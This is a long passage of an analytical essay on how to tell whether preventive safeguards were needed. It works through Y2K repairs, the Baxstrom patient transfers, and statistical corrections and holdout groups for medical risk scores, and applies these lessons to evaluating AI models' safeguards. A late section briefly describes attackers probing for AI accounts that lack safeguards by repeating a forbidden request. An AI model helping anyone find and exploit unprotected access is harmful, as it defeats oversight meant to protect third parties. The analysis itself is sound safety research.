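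### Faults found by moving the clock

Engineers could see the untreated outcome in advance by setting a system's clock to the last minutes of 1999. Chrysler did this at an assembly plant in 1997, and the security system let nobody in or out. A Swedish nuclear utility did the same in mid-1998, and the reactor's computers failed to recognise the date and shut the reactor down. Thomas adds that British officials found a fault that would have stopped the Rapier anti-aircraft missile from firing, and that BP Exploration thought finding a single error on its oil platforms had justified its whole programme.

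In these tests, the Swedish engineers had watched the unrepaired computers fail, so they did not have to infer from a lack of accidents that night that their repairs had worked. A commenter on *Y2K*, a forum post about Thomas's lecture, suggests that cheap tests like these were the decisive reason organisations acted. But fears of a catastrophe rested largely on failures spreading from one company to another, which a test of one plant cannot show.

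Not every test found a fault. The food company Kraft examined 832 of the small industrial computers that run its production lines. About 83 of them used dates, and 4% of those, or about three machines, had a fault. Kraft still had reason to check, because if it loses control of the cooking, it has to stop the line and may have to destroy the food. A sceptic can fairly object that Kraft examined more than 800 machines to find three faulty ones, though Kraft could reply that nobody knew beforehand which machines were faulty.

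Some systems still failed. Thomas lists 15 nuclear reactor shutdowns in Spain, Ukraine, Japan and the United States, a halted pumping station that cut off oil to Istanbul, and rejected credit cards in several countries. Repairs caused some of the failures. A faulty fix stopped the Pentagon from processing satellite intelligence for two and a half hours.

One Y2K failure did serious harm. In January 2000, a laboratory computer system used by nine British hospitals began calculating pregnant women's ages wrongly. As a result, more than 150 women received incorrect Down syndrome test results, and some at high risk were told they needed no further testing. The error was discovered only because a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with the condition. The case is strong evidence that the Y2K fault could injure people and that a missed failure may cause no visible disruption.

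### How unprepared the unprepared were

Quiggin's comparison holds only if Italy, Eastern Europe and small firms went without the Y2K repairs and were otherwise similar to those that had them. Defenders of the repairs dispute both points.

They argue first that other countries relied less on computers. Koskinen said this of developing countries, and Umpleby writes that much of the world had little equipment to repair. Quiggin accepts the argument for very poor countries but calls it absurd for Italy, where computers were everywhere. He adds that countries with older machines and programs should have had more trouble, since the fault came from old code. He seems right about Italy, though the argument may explain why little went wrong in countries with few computers.

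Italy is a poor example of an untreated country for another reason. Thomas quotes figures that Italians spent about 2.5 billion dollars on Y2K in 1999, or 97 dollars per telephone line. The United States spent about 195 dollars per line that year and Venezuela 38. Telephone lines are a crude measure of how much a country depends on computers, and the gap between Italy and the United States over the whole decade was probably wider because the Americans had started earlier. Even so, Italy did pay for some repairs. If half the American rate was enough, some of the American money may have been unnecessary, but Italy's case doesn't show what would have happened with no repairs.

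Much of Italy's protection also came from outside. The government appointed a Y2K coordinator only in late 1998, and for several months he had no office, staff or budget. When he asked the main utilities about their repairs, they told him they had already finished. Umpleby tentatively suggests that multinational companies had been working with Italian utilities and key businesses to protect their own operations, and that nobody had thought to tell the government. Shell, for example, ran technical courses and shared lists of vulnerable systems. This is spillover, an effect of the safeguard on cases that did not officially receive it. Spillover makes unprepared countries look safer than they would have been without outside help, so comparing prepared countries with them understates what the repairs achieved.

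In late 1999, several Western governments dropped plans to evacuate diplomatic staff from countries they considered at risk, and Quiggin and Umpleby explain the decision differently. Quiggin takes it as a sign that officials had quietly downgraded the threat, since those countries had made little further effort. Umpleby reports that American embassies had asked the multinationals, which depended on the same utilities, and learned that the utilities were in good shape. Umpleby's account is better supported because he describes what the embassies asked and what they heard. It fits Russia and Ukraine less well, since the US government still let embassy families leave those two countries, and the complete absence of trouble there surprised even people who had helped with the repairs.

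Late starters could also borrow tools and knowledge. In 1996 repairs cost one or two dollars per line of code, and Thomas says that automated tools eventually brought this down to a few cents. Early starters published lists of vulnerable devices, so others could look for only those. According to an article in The Conversation, suppliers also distributed software patches worldwide, which protected customers who had done nothing themselves.

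Quiggin has two replies to this. He says that if safety had really required people to inspect vast numbers of individual devices, nobody could have achieved it by borrowing, and that if borrowing did work, Australia could have waited and borrowed too. The first reply works against the most alarming accounts of embedded chips, but not against the explanation that patches and tools were shared. The second is a serious objection to what Australia spent, because a medium-sized country could have let others pay for the tools. Every country could not have waited, however, because somebody had to develop the tools.

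Many countries used even cheaper measures. The Senate committee found that most fixes abroad were temporary and consisted of turning computer clocks back. Operators elsewhere, including those at power stations in Russia and Ukraine, switched to manual control for the night. According to one report at Umpleby's conference, so much equipment was switched off on New Year's Eve that electricity use fell to about a third of normal, and other plants could easily cover for any that failed. Such measures protected countries that had repaired little, but they also suggest that cheaper precautions would often have been enough.

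### Failures that nobody reported

Another explanation for the quiet is that many failures went unreported. In surveys taken before the new year, over 70% of American companies said they had already had Y2K glitches, but the public had heard of almost none of them. The Senate committee pointed out that neither companies nor countries had any incentive to report problems. It noted that 32 countries, including Australia, Britain and Germany, had told the international coordination centre that they had no incidents, although reliable news services had described many. The American command centre asked only for reports of failures above a set level of seriousness, and very few qualified because technicians fixed most problems quickly.

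Quiggin argues that the survey result supports his own case. If most companies had glitches and fixed them so fast that nobody noticed, then fixing on failure worked. This is convincing for ordinary office systems. Firms can hide a wrong invoice but not a blackout, so under-reporting cannot conceal the kind of disaster that would have justified the largest spending. But it can conceal errors like the one in the British laboratories, where fixing on failure came too late for some of the women.

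### A real fault and a reasonable bill

Arguments about Y2K often fail to separate the claim that the fault was real from the claim that the spending was proportionate. Clock tests and actual failures show that the fault was real. In *Y2K*, which returns to the subject after 25 years, even Quiggin agrees that systems which depended on correct dates needed repair and that for programmers in large organisations the effort was a success. Thomas accepts that suppliers, consultants and headline writers exaggerated the threat to some extent. Some suppliers made customers replace equipment that had never contained a clock.

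People still dispute how much of the money did any good. Quiggin sat on the board of a government body that mainly produced reports, and it was advised to check even its microwave ovens. An evaluator would have to compare the cost of each kind of check with the faults it found and the harm those faults would have done. Governments never tried to make this comparison. Australia accounted for a programme it valued at 12 billion Australian dollars in a 17-page report, and did not try to weigh costs against benefits.

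The Senate committee judged the spending justified, but it used a different test. It asked whether the effort was reasonable given what people knew in 1998 and early 1999, when the forecasts for embedded chips were still thousands of times too high. Quiggin thinks the evidence of early 1999 was already enough to justify a cheaper approach. Both could be right, since it may have been reasonable to start the effort but a mistake not to stop it.

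Quiggin explains that failure by incentives. A manager who recommended waiting would get little credit if nothing happened and heavy blame, perhaps a lawsuit, if something did. A manager who recommended full repairs was safe either way, because the absence of serious problems "could always be attributed to the success of the remediation program". The repairs may still have been useful, but their advocates' satisfaction afterwards is poor evidence that they were needed, since any quiet outcome would have satisfied them. The sceptics were equally satisfied, and Quiggin recalls that everyone claimed victory on the day.

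The public mostly came to agree with the sceptics. In a 2000 survey of 1,750 computer professionals and consumers, 63% thought Y2K had been mostly hype. They were right about microwave ovens, but clock tests had shown that other parts of the danger were real. Dismissing those parts as hype was an example of the preparedness paradox, in which successful preparation makes a danger look exaggerated.

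### The Baxstrom patients

A court ruling gave researchers a much cleaner comparison. Johnnie Baxstrom went to prison in New York after an arrest for assault in 1958. In 1961 the state found him mentally ill and moved him to Dannemora, a secure hospital for convicted criminals. His sentence ended that December, but psychiatrists considered him too dangerous for an ordinary hospital, and he stayed at Dannemora. In February 1966 the Supreme Court ruled that New York had denied him equal protection of the law by holding him without a jury trial or a proper review of whether he was dangerous. A jury freed him in May, and he died during epileptic seizures in June.

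The ruling applied to others in the same legal position. New York moved 967 patients from its two secure hospitals to 18 ordinary ones, whose staff were afraid of them. The Court had objected to the procedure and had not found that any of these people were safe, so New York removed the safeguard for a reason unrelated to how dangerous each patient was.

Henry Steadman and Joseph Cocozza, researchers in New York, followed the patients for about four and a half years. Their team collected hospital records for all 967 but coded them in detail for only 246, made up of 199 randomly chosen men and all 47 women. Of these 246, 15% took part in an assaultive incident in an ordinary hospital before their first release, and another 5% did so later, in the community or after returning to hospital. Steadman's paper *Implications from the Baxstrom Experience*, presented in March 1973, shows that the combined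 20% comes from this sample, but people usually quote it as 20% of all 967 patients, as Steadman did in a later book chapter.

The 20% is therefore the share of patients with at least one assault in their hospital, aftercare or criminal records over about four years. It does not measure how often they attacked people or how badly they hurt them. The margin of error for a sample of this size is about plus or minus five percentage points. Women made up 19% of the sample but only 5% of all the patients. Steadman does not mention correcting for this, though a correction could hardly change the result by more than a few points.

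Serious crime was rarer. Police arrested 21 (17%) of the 121 patients in the sample who spent time in the community, over an average of almost two and a half years. Courts convicted nine, and only three of the convictions were for felonies (grand larceny, possession of a dangerous weapon and robbery). Only 26 of all 967 patients went back to a secure hospital up to 1970.

Steadman concluded that the patients "were not very dangerous" and that psychiatrists had been much too cautious. But he also had figures for 359 patients whom the same hospitals had transferred with the psychiatrists' approval in the previous two years, and those figures point to a different conclusion about the psychiatrists' judgement.

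| | Moved because of the ruling | Moved earlier with psychiatrists' approval |
|---|---|---|
| Average age of men | 48 | 58 |
| Average age of women | 51 | 64 |
| Any recorded assault | 20% | 6% |
| Released into the community | 49% | 36% |
| Arrested after release | 17% | 12% |

The patients whom psychiatrists had wanted to hold back were more than three times as likely to assault someone. For groups of this size, a difference that large is very unlikely to be chance. The psychiatrists' judgement therefore had some validity, since the patients they rated as more dangerous were more dangerous on average. Age may account for much of the difference, because the approved patients were at least ten years older and more of them died during the follow-up. The difference in arrests is much smaller, and with only about 120 or 130 released patients in each group, it could easily be chance.

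Knowing that a group is more dangerous does not help much in identifying its dangerous members. Steadman's team scored the patients' criminal histories from 0 to 15. The men averaged 6.0 overall, and those who later returned to a secure hospital averaged 9.2. Yet more than 90% of the men who scored 9 or above never returned.

### Objections to the Baxstrom result

As Steadman himself stressed, the patients were not typical of people whom courts now judge dangerous. They were middle-aged and had spent an average of 14 years in secure hospitals. Some may well have been dangerous when they arrived and become less so with age. Steadman was also studying 540 men whom courts had more recently found unfit for trial, whose average age was 30. When the director of one secure hospital assumed that Steadman wanted all such hospitals closed, Steadman replied that he had not meant that.

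The transfer also removed only part of the safeguard. Half the patients were still in ordinary hospitals in October 1970, where staff had dreaded their arrival and may have watched them more closely than other patients. Closer watching could have prevented some assaults, but it could also have led staff to record incidents they would otherwise have ignored. The study therefore measured the remaining risk under a weaker safeguard, and the untreated risk could have been higher.

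People also disagree about what the 20% means. Steadman read it as proof of excessive caution, because four in five patients had no recorded assault. But the psychiatrists had said only that the patients were too dangerous for an ordinary hospital, without giving a probability. Nobody can tell, therefore, whether they expected most of the patients to become violent, and were badly wrong, or thought the risk was one in five and considered that too high, in which case the result supports them.

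### Sexual offenders and juveniles

Later releases show a similar pattern. California can class people as sexually violent predators if it considers them likely to commit further sexual violence, and can then confine them in a locked hospital after their prison sentences. *Assessing the Real Risk of Sexually Violent Predators* (Tamara Rice Lave and Franklin Zimring, 2018) describes a study of people who left such a hospital without being treated there. Within 4.8 years, police had arrested 6.5% of them for a new sex crime.

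This is a low figure for a group whose label is in effect a prediction that they will reoffend. But it counts only arrests, and many sex crimes go unreported, so the true rate of offending was probably higher. The "untreated" patients had not gone through the hospital's therapy, but they had all spent time in confinement and grown older there. If the courts released the people they considered safest, the figure would also understate the risk of those who stayed. The Baxstrom ruling is less affected by this last problem because it applied to a whole legal category.

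*Preventive Detention and the Judicial Prediction of Dangerousness for Juveniles* (Fagan and Guggenheim, 1996) has the advantage of a comparison group. For a time, a federal court order prevented New York from detaining juveniles before trial merely because a judge expected them to commit another crime, so some juveniles went free even though a judge had considered them dangerous enough to hold. Fagan and Guggenheim compared them with similar juveniles whom judges had not marked for detention. Police rearrested about 40% of those considered dangerous and about 16% of the comparison group.

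The judges' predictions were therefore informative, since the juveniles they had marked were about two and a half times as likely to be arrested. But acting on those predictions would have meant detaining six young people who were not arrested again for every four who were. Whether that is acceptable depends on how one weighs a crime against an unnecessary detention, which no follow-up study can settle. The groups were small, so the percentages are uncertain, and police may have paid more attention to young people who already had a reputation with the court.

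### Why the releases test a prediction better

The main difference between the releases and Y2K is who went without the safeguard. In New York, judges removed it for legal reasons from people whom psychiatrists or other judges had already labeled dangerous. Countries and firms chose how much to spend on Y2K, and those with less to lose had less reason to spend. They also benefited from other people's repairs, whereas keeping one patient locked up does little to protect another in an ordinary hospital.

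Steadman's team also had a list of every patient in the sample and could look each one up in hospital and police files. Those files missed some violence but covered everyone in roughly the same way. No comparable list of computer systems existed for Y2K, and companies chose whether to report failures, so nobody could say what share of unrepaired systems had failed or how many of those failures had mattered.

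Assault and arrest were also common enough to count, whereas the collapse people feared from Y2K could have happened only once. Among 246 patients, a rate of 20% means about 49 people, which is plenty for an estimate and a comparison. If psychiatrists had instead been predicting a harm that strikes one patient in 10,000, there would have been about a 91% chance of seeing no cases among the 967 transferred patients.

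## Medical risk scores: statistical correction and holdout groups

The Baxstrom ruling created something close to an accidental holdout, a group that goes without the safeguard so that researchers can see what happens to it. Court rulings seldom create such groups in medicine. Doctors routinely act on risk scores, so the people who maintain those scores have to estimate what would have happened to treated patients without the treatment. They can correct the data statistically afterwards or plan a holdout in advance.

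### The treatment paradox

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a score for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The score warns doctors when a patient will probably develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. The doctors give fluids and a steroid, and the patient's blood pressure holds. Fewer emergencies then occur than the score predicted, so it seems to overestimate the risk. This treatment paradox can lead doctors to stop trusting the scores that help most.

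Balcarcel and colleagues suggest measuring how often doctors follow the warnings. If they nearly always do, a score that seems to be getting worse may be working. But a score that was too high from the start could produce the same data.

Updating the score can make the error permanent. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. Doctors treat more intensively when the score is higher. If statisticians keep refitting the score to treated patients' outcomes, it can settle at about 30%, because a score of 30% leads to milder treatment that leaves the risk at 30%.

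Suppose doctors give full treatment at a score of 60% and proportionally less below that. With the original score of 50%, the patient gets five-sixths of the full treatment, which lowers the risk to about 17%. Statisticians refit the score to 17%, doctors then treat less, and the risk rises to 39%. The next two rounds give risks of 24% and 34%, and the score eventually settles at 30%. Its predictions then match the outcomes, so an ordinary accuracy check finds no error. But the score no longer estimates the untreated risk, and the patient gets weaker treatment than a 50% risk warrants.

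Researchers have often overlooked the problem. In *Treatment use in prognostic model research*, Pajouheshnia, Damen and colleagues (2017) reviewed 302 articles published up to mid-2013 on scores for heart disease and stroke. They found that 30% did not mention treatment, and only three reported whether patients' medication changed during the study.

The review also clarifies what "untreated" should mean. A score that helps doctors decide who gets a kidney transplant should estimate the risk of death without a transplant but with the dialysis patients would receive anyway. By the same reasoning, an AI model's untreated risk is the risk without the safeguards its rating triggers, but with the ordinary defences of banks and power grids still in place.

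### Dropping treated patients or adding treatment to the model

The simplest correction is to drop everyone who got the treatment and check the score on the rest. Pajouheshnia, Peelen and colleagues (2017), in *Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model*, tested this on simulated patients, whose untreated risk they knew. In each run, they built a score from 1,000 untreated patients and checked it on 1,000 others, some of whom received a treatment. In the standard case, half of the second group received the treatment, it halved the odds of the bad outcome, and patients at higher risk were more likely to be treated. They ran 15 scenarios 10,000 times each, varying who got the treatment, how well it worked and whether a hidden factor affected both treatment and outcome.

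The score was built correctly, so any large fault in the check came from the treatment. In the standard case, checking the score without accounting for treatment gave only 76 observed events for every 100 predicted. The figure ranged from 49, when three-quarters of patients got a strong treatment, to 96, when a quarter got a weak one.

Dropping treated patients worked well when treatment was random, as in a drug trial, although it halved the data. When higher-risk patients were more likely to get treatment, the number of events again matched the prediction, but the match was misleading because dropping treated patients had excluded many of those at high risk. The check therefore barely tested the score on the people for whom it matters most.

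Researchers can also add treatment to the model as a predictor and then calculate each patient's risk as if the patient were untreated. Pajouheshnia and colleagues advise against this for checking an existing score. Refitting changes the score, so the check no longer applies to the version doctors use, and the extra information can make the score look better than it was. The analyst also has to specify correctly how the treatment's effect differs between patients. Lowering all the predictions until their average matches the outcomes is no better, because it can hide real errors in the score. Adding treatment is more defensible when researchers are building a new score, and the review of heart disease studies recommends considering it then.

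### Reweighting patients to imitate an untreated population

A more careful correction drops the treated patients and gives extra weight to the untreated patients who resemble them. The analyst estimates each patient's chance of treatment from their records, then weights each untreated patient by one divided by the chance of going untreated. If doctors treat 80% of patients of a certain kind, each untreated patient of that kind counts five times, once for themselves and four times for the treated patients.

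The table shows how the methods did in four of the simulated scenarios. Each cell gives the number of events for every 100 predicted, followed by a measure of how well the score ranks patients, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The correct values are 100 and 0.67 (0.62 in the last row).

| Who got the treatment | Ignoring treatment | Dropping treated patients | Reweighting, then dropping |
|---|---|---|---|
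| Half the patients, at random | 79; 0.66 | 100; 0.67 | 100; 0.67 |
| Higher-risk patients more often | 76; 0.63 | 101; 0.65 | 100; 0.66 |
| 95% of patients with a risk above 18% | 72; 0.59 | 101; 0.60 | 98; 0.57 |
| Higher-risk patients more often, with a strong hidden factor | 76; 0.61 | 39; 0.57 | 38; 0.57 |

Reweighting worked when the records contained everything that affected both treatment and outcome and some patients of every kind went untreated. With a strong hidden factor, it gave 38 events for every 100 predicted, much further from the truth than the 76 from ignoring treatment. With a weaker hidden factor, reweighting was better than ignoring treatment. An analyst with real patients cannot tell from the data which of these situations applies.

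Patients also start treatment at different times, which a single weight cannot account for. In *Prediction under interventions*, Keogh and van Geloven (2023) therefore follow each patient only until the patient departs from the treatment plan under study, a step called artificial censoring. To check a prediction of risk without treatment, for example, they end a patient's record when treatment begins. They then give more weight to similar patients who are still untreated, updating the weights over time. In their simulations, the method recovered the score's true accuracy when its assumptions held, and it detected scores that the researchers had deliberately made worse. When they broke the assumptions, the results were biased, but in 58 of 64 comparisons they were less biased than results from selecting only the untreated patients.

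Keogh and van Geloven applied the method to 43,190 people who joined the American waiting list for a liver transplant. Their models estimated the average three-year risk of dying, or of leaving the list because of worsening health, at 54.1% without a transplant and 11.7% with one. After reweighting, the number of these events without a transplant was 98% of the number predicted. This result is encouraging because many of these patients never experienced the untreated outcome being predicted. The scarcity of donor livers probably helps, since some very ill patients wait while similar patients get a transplant.

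Other researchers simulate an untreated population. In *Predicting disease progression under a "treatment-naive" counterfactual scenario in a competing risks framework* (2026), Zugna, Destefanis and colleagues studied 710 men with prostate cancer in Turin, 302 of whom had their prostate removed within six months. They estimated each man's monthly chance of the cancer spreading and of dying from something else, and used these estimates to simulate 7,090 men who never had the operation. The cancer spread in 523 of the simulated men, or about 52 per 710, compared with 48 of the 710 real men. The existing score ranked the simulated men almost as well as a score fitted to them.

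This check is partly circular, because the fitted equations determine what can happen to the imaginary men. In the real data, men who had the operation died of other causes at less than half the rate of men who did not. A prostate operation is unlikely to prevent that many unrelated deaths, so surgeons had probably chosen healthier men, in ways that the records did not fully capture. Zugna and colleagues say their analysis is not an independent validation.

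### Scores that doctors use repeatedly

An AI developer assesses successive models while its earlier safeguards are still affecting outcomes. Doctors face a similar difficulty when they reassess patients whose earlier treatment may still be affecting their risk. Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, using the records of four million people in Britain and a score for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease.

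They illustrate it with an imaginary patient, Jane, who is 65 and has diabetes and high blood pressure. An ordinary prediction model puts her risk at 17.7% if she takes blood pressure drugs and 15.3% if she doesn't. The drugs appear harmful, probably because the people who take them tend to be less healthy. Researchers can fix this by adding the drugs' effect measured in trials to the model, which gives 12.8% with the drugs and 17.3% without.

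Jane starts the drugs and returns three months later with lower blood pressure. Nothing else about her has changed. The corrected model now estimates her risk at 11.1% with the drugs and 15.0% without. These estimates are too low because the model counts the drugs' benefit twice, once because she takes them and again because her blood pressure is lower. Sperrin and colleagues solve this by continuing to use her blood pressure from before treatment. Her estimates then stay at 13.0% with the drugs and 17.5% without at both visits.

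Verifying these estimates is harder. In their main check, Sperrin and colleagues used the same drug effects they had built into the models to estimate what would have happened to patients under a different treatment. The check can therefore reveal other errors but not a wrong drug effect. They also tried Keogh and van Geloven's method, which does not depend on those effects. It made one of their models look inaccurate, but a few patients received very large weights, so the four million records provided far less usable information than a sample of that size normally would. The analysis also reversed the apparent effects of treatment, a sign that hidden differences between patients remained. Sperrin and colleagues conclude that a non-circular evaluation "remains challenging".

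### Why a strict threshold defeats the corrections

All these methods use untreated patients to stand in for treated ones, so they need both treated and untreated patients at every level of risk. If doctors treat everyone above a threshold, dropping the treated patients removes everyone above it. Adding treatment to the model doesn't help, because there are no untreated patients above the threshold to compare with. A simulation can still produce estimates, but only by assuming that the pattern among low-risk patients continues among high-risk ones.

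Reweighting becomes less reliable as the overlap between treated and untreated patients shrinks. If 5% of similar patients go untreated, each untreated patient counts 20 times. If 0.1% do, each counts 1,000 times, so one unusual patient can decide the result. If none do, the weight is undefined and there are no untreated patients to apply it to.

The third row of the table comes close to this situation. Reweighting ranked patients worse there than any other method did, even though 5% of those above the threshold were still untreated. The average of 98 events per 100 predicted was close to correct, but results varied so much between runs that a single study could easily have found 50 or 150.

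If a rule required safeguards on every flagged AI model, releasing more models would not create overlap, because there would still be no unprotected flagged models to compare with the protected ones. The developer could extrapolate from weaker models that it released without the safeguards, but it would have to assume that risk keeps rising in the same way beyond the threshold, which is much of what the score is meant to predict.

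### Planned holdouts

Scotland's health service calculates a score called SPARRA every month for almost the whole population, to help family doctors find people who may soon need emergency hospital care. It introduced the third version in 2012–13 and used it for about ten years without refitting. Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024), in *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, built the fourth version from records for 2013 to 2018, when doctors could already see and act on the third. Most of the records they excluded belonged to people without a score from the earlier version. These people would not have been a fair comparison group anyway, because they weren't chosen at random. If doctors rarely acted on the scores, the resulting error may be small, but it is hard to know without a holdout group.

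Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues, three of whom also worked on SPARRA, propose creating the comparison group deliberately by randomly dividing patients into an intervention group and a holdout group. Doctors see and act on the scores of patients in the intervention group. Nobody calculates scores for the holdout patients, who get the care doctors would give without them. Statisticians then fit the next version of the score to the holdout patients alone.

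The holdout group needs to be selected at random, so that a patient's place in it has nothing to do with their health. Patients who had a score but went untreated are not an adequate substitute, because doctors had reasons for leaving them untreated and the records may not contain those reasons.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues explain the design with a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Before the score exists, a single arrow runs from a patient's characteristics, such as age and blood pressure, to the outcome. Once doctors use the score, the intervention group has a second route, which runs from the characteristics to the score, then through the doctors' response to the outcome. The holdout group still has only the direct arrow. A new score fitted to the holdout group therefore estimates the risk without the old score's influence. In the next period, doctors use the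 new score on a new intervention group, and statisticians set aside a new holdout group.

Doctors who learn from the score which signs are dangerous may start treating holdout patients the same way as the other group. This spillover can blur the difference between the groups. One remedy is to give each group its own doctors. Balcarcel and colleagues discuss a similar design in which researchers randomly choose whole hospitals or wards to use a score. Such trials show whether using the score helps patients, but they can take several years, and the score may be out of date before they finish.

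### How large a holdout should be

A small holdout produces an inaccurate new score, which harms everyone who relies on it later. A large one leaves more people without a score now. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues write the total cost as

ℓ(*n*) = *k*₁*n* + *k*₂(*n*)(*N* − *n*)

where *N* is the total number of patients and *n* is the number held out. The average cost for a patient without a score is *k*₁, and *k*₂(*n*) is the average cost for a patient whose score comes from *n* holdout patients. As *n* grows, *k*₂(*n*) falls, but each additional patient improves the score less than the one before. The total cost therefore falls at first and later rises, and the best size is the one at which it is lowest.

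If the error in the score shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, the best holdout size grows with the square root of the population size *N*. A population four times as large needs a holdout only twice as large, so a smaller share of people go without a score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues advise choosing a slightly larger holdout when in doubt, because losses can rise much faster when the holdout is too small than when it is too large.

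Their main mathematical result concerns repeated updates. Here *N* is the number of patients per year, *n* is the size of each holdout, and δ is the time between updates in years. The yearly cost, beyond what a perfect score would leave, has three main parts:

- The true risk drifts while an old score is in use, which costs an amount proportional to δ*N*.
- Holdout patients go without a score, which costs an amount proportional to *n*/δ.
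- Each new score contains some error because it comes from a limited number of patients, which costs an amount proportional to *N*/*n*.

If *n* grows as *N*^(1/3) and δ shrinks as *N*^(−1/3), all three parts of the total cost grow as *N*^(2/3). A population 1,000 times as large then has 100 times the total cost, so the cost per patient falls to a tenth. If statisticians never update the score, or keep refitting it to treated patients, the total cost grows at least in proportion to *N*, so the cost per patient does not approach zero as *N* grows.

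The proof assumes that the true risk changes enough to make updates necessary, but gradually enough for a new score to remain useful for a while. It also assumes that the squared error of the score shrinks as 1/*n*, that the harm from a bad score is proportional to that squared error, and that patients arrive independently and at a steady rate. If the type of model is too simple to capture the true risk, some error remains however large the holdout is, and the total harm under this approach also grows in proportion to *N*.

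Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that any method with a lasting bias eventually costs more than a holdout. They argue that all methods without a holdout have such a bias, but they do not prove this for every case, so the comparison with other methods is not fully conclusive. They accept that another method could cost less if researchers had detailed records of treatment or knew that the risk was not drifting.

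Their practical example is pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy. Aspirin lowers the risk but carries a slight risk itself, so doctors use a score called ASPRE to decide who should take it. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues imagine a population of five million with 80,000 pregnancies a year and a score that is updated every five years. They estimate that the best number to hold out is 10,271 of the 400,000 pregnancies in that time, or about 2.6% (90% confidence interval 8,103 to 12,438). A second method, which makes fewer assumptions about how the score improves with more data, gives 13,313. The expected number of cases over the five years is almost the same for both, at 8,172 and 8,164.

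These figures are an illustration, not a recommendation for a real hospital. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues did not have the original ASPRE data, so they used artificial data to estimate how quickly the score would improve. They also write that aspirin reduces the risk to 63% of its untreated level, but their formulas reduce it to 37%.

### Whether a holdout is ethical

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues admit that a holdout "appears ethically tenuous" but argue that refusing to use one is often worse. Without a holdout, the score becomes less accurate for everyone, and some people at high risk miss a treatment they need. A holdout confines most of that harm to a small group. In the pre-eclampsia example, their figures imply roughly 17 to 32 additional cases among the 10,271 women held out, depending on which of two estimates for ordinary care one uses.

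One objection is that the women in the holdout bear a risk for the benefit of others. Doctors in a typical drug trial don't yet know which group will do better, but here they already believe that the score helps, since otherwise they would not want to update it. The benefit also comes in the next period, after these women have given birth. A holdout can reduce the total number of cases, but that doesn't show that a hospital may impose the risk on people who have not agreed to it.

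The argument for a holdout group is strongest when ordinary care is good and the disease is mild. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues mention tooth decay and minor sexually transmitted infections as cases where going without a score would do little harm. They also recognise that in some settings it is unacceptable for even one person to go without a score, which they represent as an infinite *k*₁. No holdout is possible in those settings, and people have to accept a less accurate score.

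### Why holdouts do not work for catastrophic AI risk

A holdout of 10,271 pregnancies would include more than 200 cases of pre-eclampsia, enough to learn from. An AI developer has far fewer cases to work with. If it had five models above its threshold and randomly left two unprotected, those two would still differ from the other three in capability, customers and release date, and nobody could separate the effects of these differences from the effect of the safeguards.

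A developer has millions of user accounts, so it could hold out accounts instead of models. But the harm would then reach people outside the holdout. When a pregnant woman goes without a score, she and her baby bear the added risk. Someone who uses an unprotected account to attack a power grid harms people who may never have used the model or agreed to an experiment. One account could be enough for such an attack, so leaving only 1% of accounts unprotected would not limit the harm to 1% of what it would be if every account were unprotected.

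Attackers would also look for the unprotected accounts, whereas a disease cannot choose patients who have no score. If 1% of accounts lacked the safeguard, an attacker who opened 100 accounts would have a 63% chance of getting at least one of them. The attacker could identify it by sending the same forbidden request from each account. Misuse would then concentrate in the holdout, at a higher rate than if every account were unprotected, and the protected accounts would have less misuse than usual because attackers had moved to the holdout. Comparing the two groups would therefore overstate both the untreated risk and the safeguard's effectiveness.

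Severity alone does not rule out a holdout. In the formula for choosing a holdout's size, a more serious disease increases both the harm from an inaccurate score and the harm from having no score, so the best size may stay the same. The larger obstacle is that a catastrophe cannot be undone. A hospital accepts some additional cases of disease now because it will use the better score on many later patients, but after a large enough disaster there may be no comparable later cases in which to use it. The mathematics also assumes that cases are independent and that risk changes gradually, but attackers can copy one another's methods, and a new AI model can be much more capable than the last.

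A holdout would be more reasonable for AI harms that resemble tooth decay. The harms would have to be frequent enough to measure, mild, easy to reverse, and largely confined to users who had agreed to take part. Nobody should benefit from seeking out the unprotected group. For example, a developer might use a score to predict when a coding assistant will make a mistake, and have a second program review the work when the score is high. For users who had consented and kept backups, the developer could skip that review on a small random share of low-stakes tasks and count the mistakes.

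Spam is less suitable for a holdout. A short increase in junk messages would do little lasting damage, but the messages would go to people outside the experiment, and spammers would have a reason to look for accounts without the filter. For more serious harms, a developer may still be able to weaken a safeguard without removing it. Even a successful holdout for coding mistakes would test only the score for coding mistakes. A developer that predicts those well could still be wrong about whether anyone will use its model to attack a power grid.

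## Varying the safeguard in strictness, timing and coverage

A partial intervention is a safeguard that varies in strength, timing or coverage. Everyone keeps some protection, but some people get more of it or get it sooner, so an investigator can compare the groups. The harm has to happen often enough for the investigator to count cases, so these designs work far better for studying everyday misuse of AI models than for studying rare events such as an attack on a power grid.

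### Judges of different strictness

In New York City, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant goes home or waits for trial in jail. A score that predicts who will miss court is hard to check, because a defendant in jail can't miss it. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) partly got around this problem by using the fact that some judges release more people than others. They drew on 758,027 cases from 2008 to 2013 and tested their algorithm on defendants it had not been trained on. The judges, who never saw the algorithm's scores, had released about 74% of defendants, and about 15% of those released missed court.

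Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 80. If the court assigns cases without regard to who the defendant is, both kinds of judge see similar people. The researcher takes the 90 defendants the lenient judges released and removes the ten with the highest risk scores, as if the algorithm had jailed them. That leaves 80, the same number that the strict judges released. If fewer of these 80 missed court than of the strict judges' 80, the algorithm was better than the strict judges at choosing whom to hold. Both groups were released, so their outcomes are on record and the researcher doesn't have to guess how a jailed defendant would have behaved.

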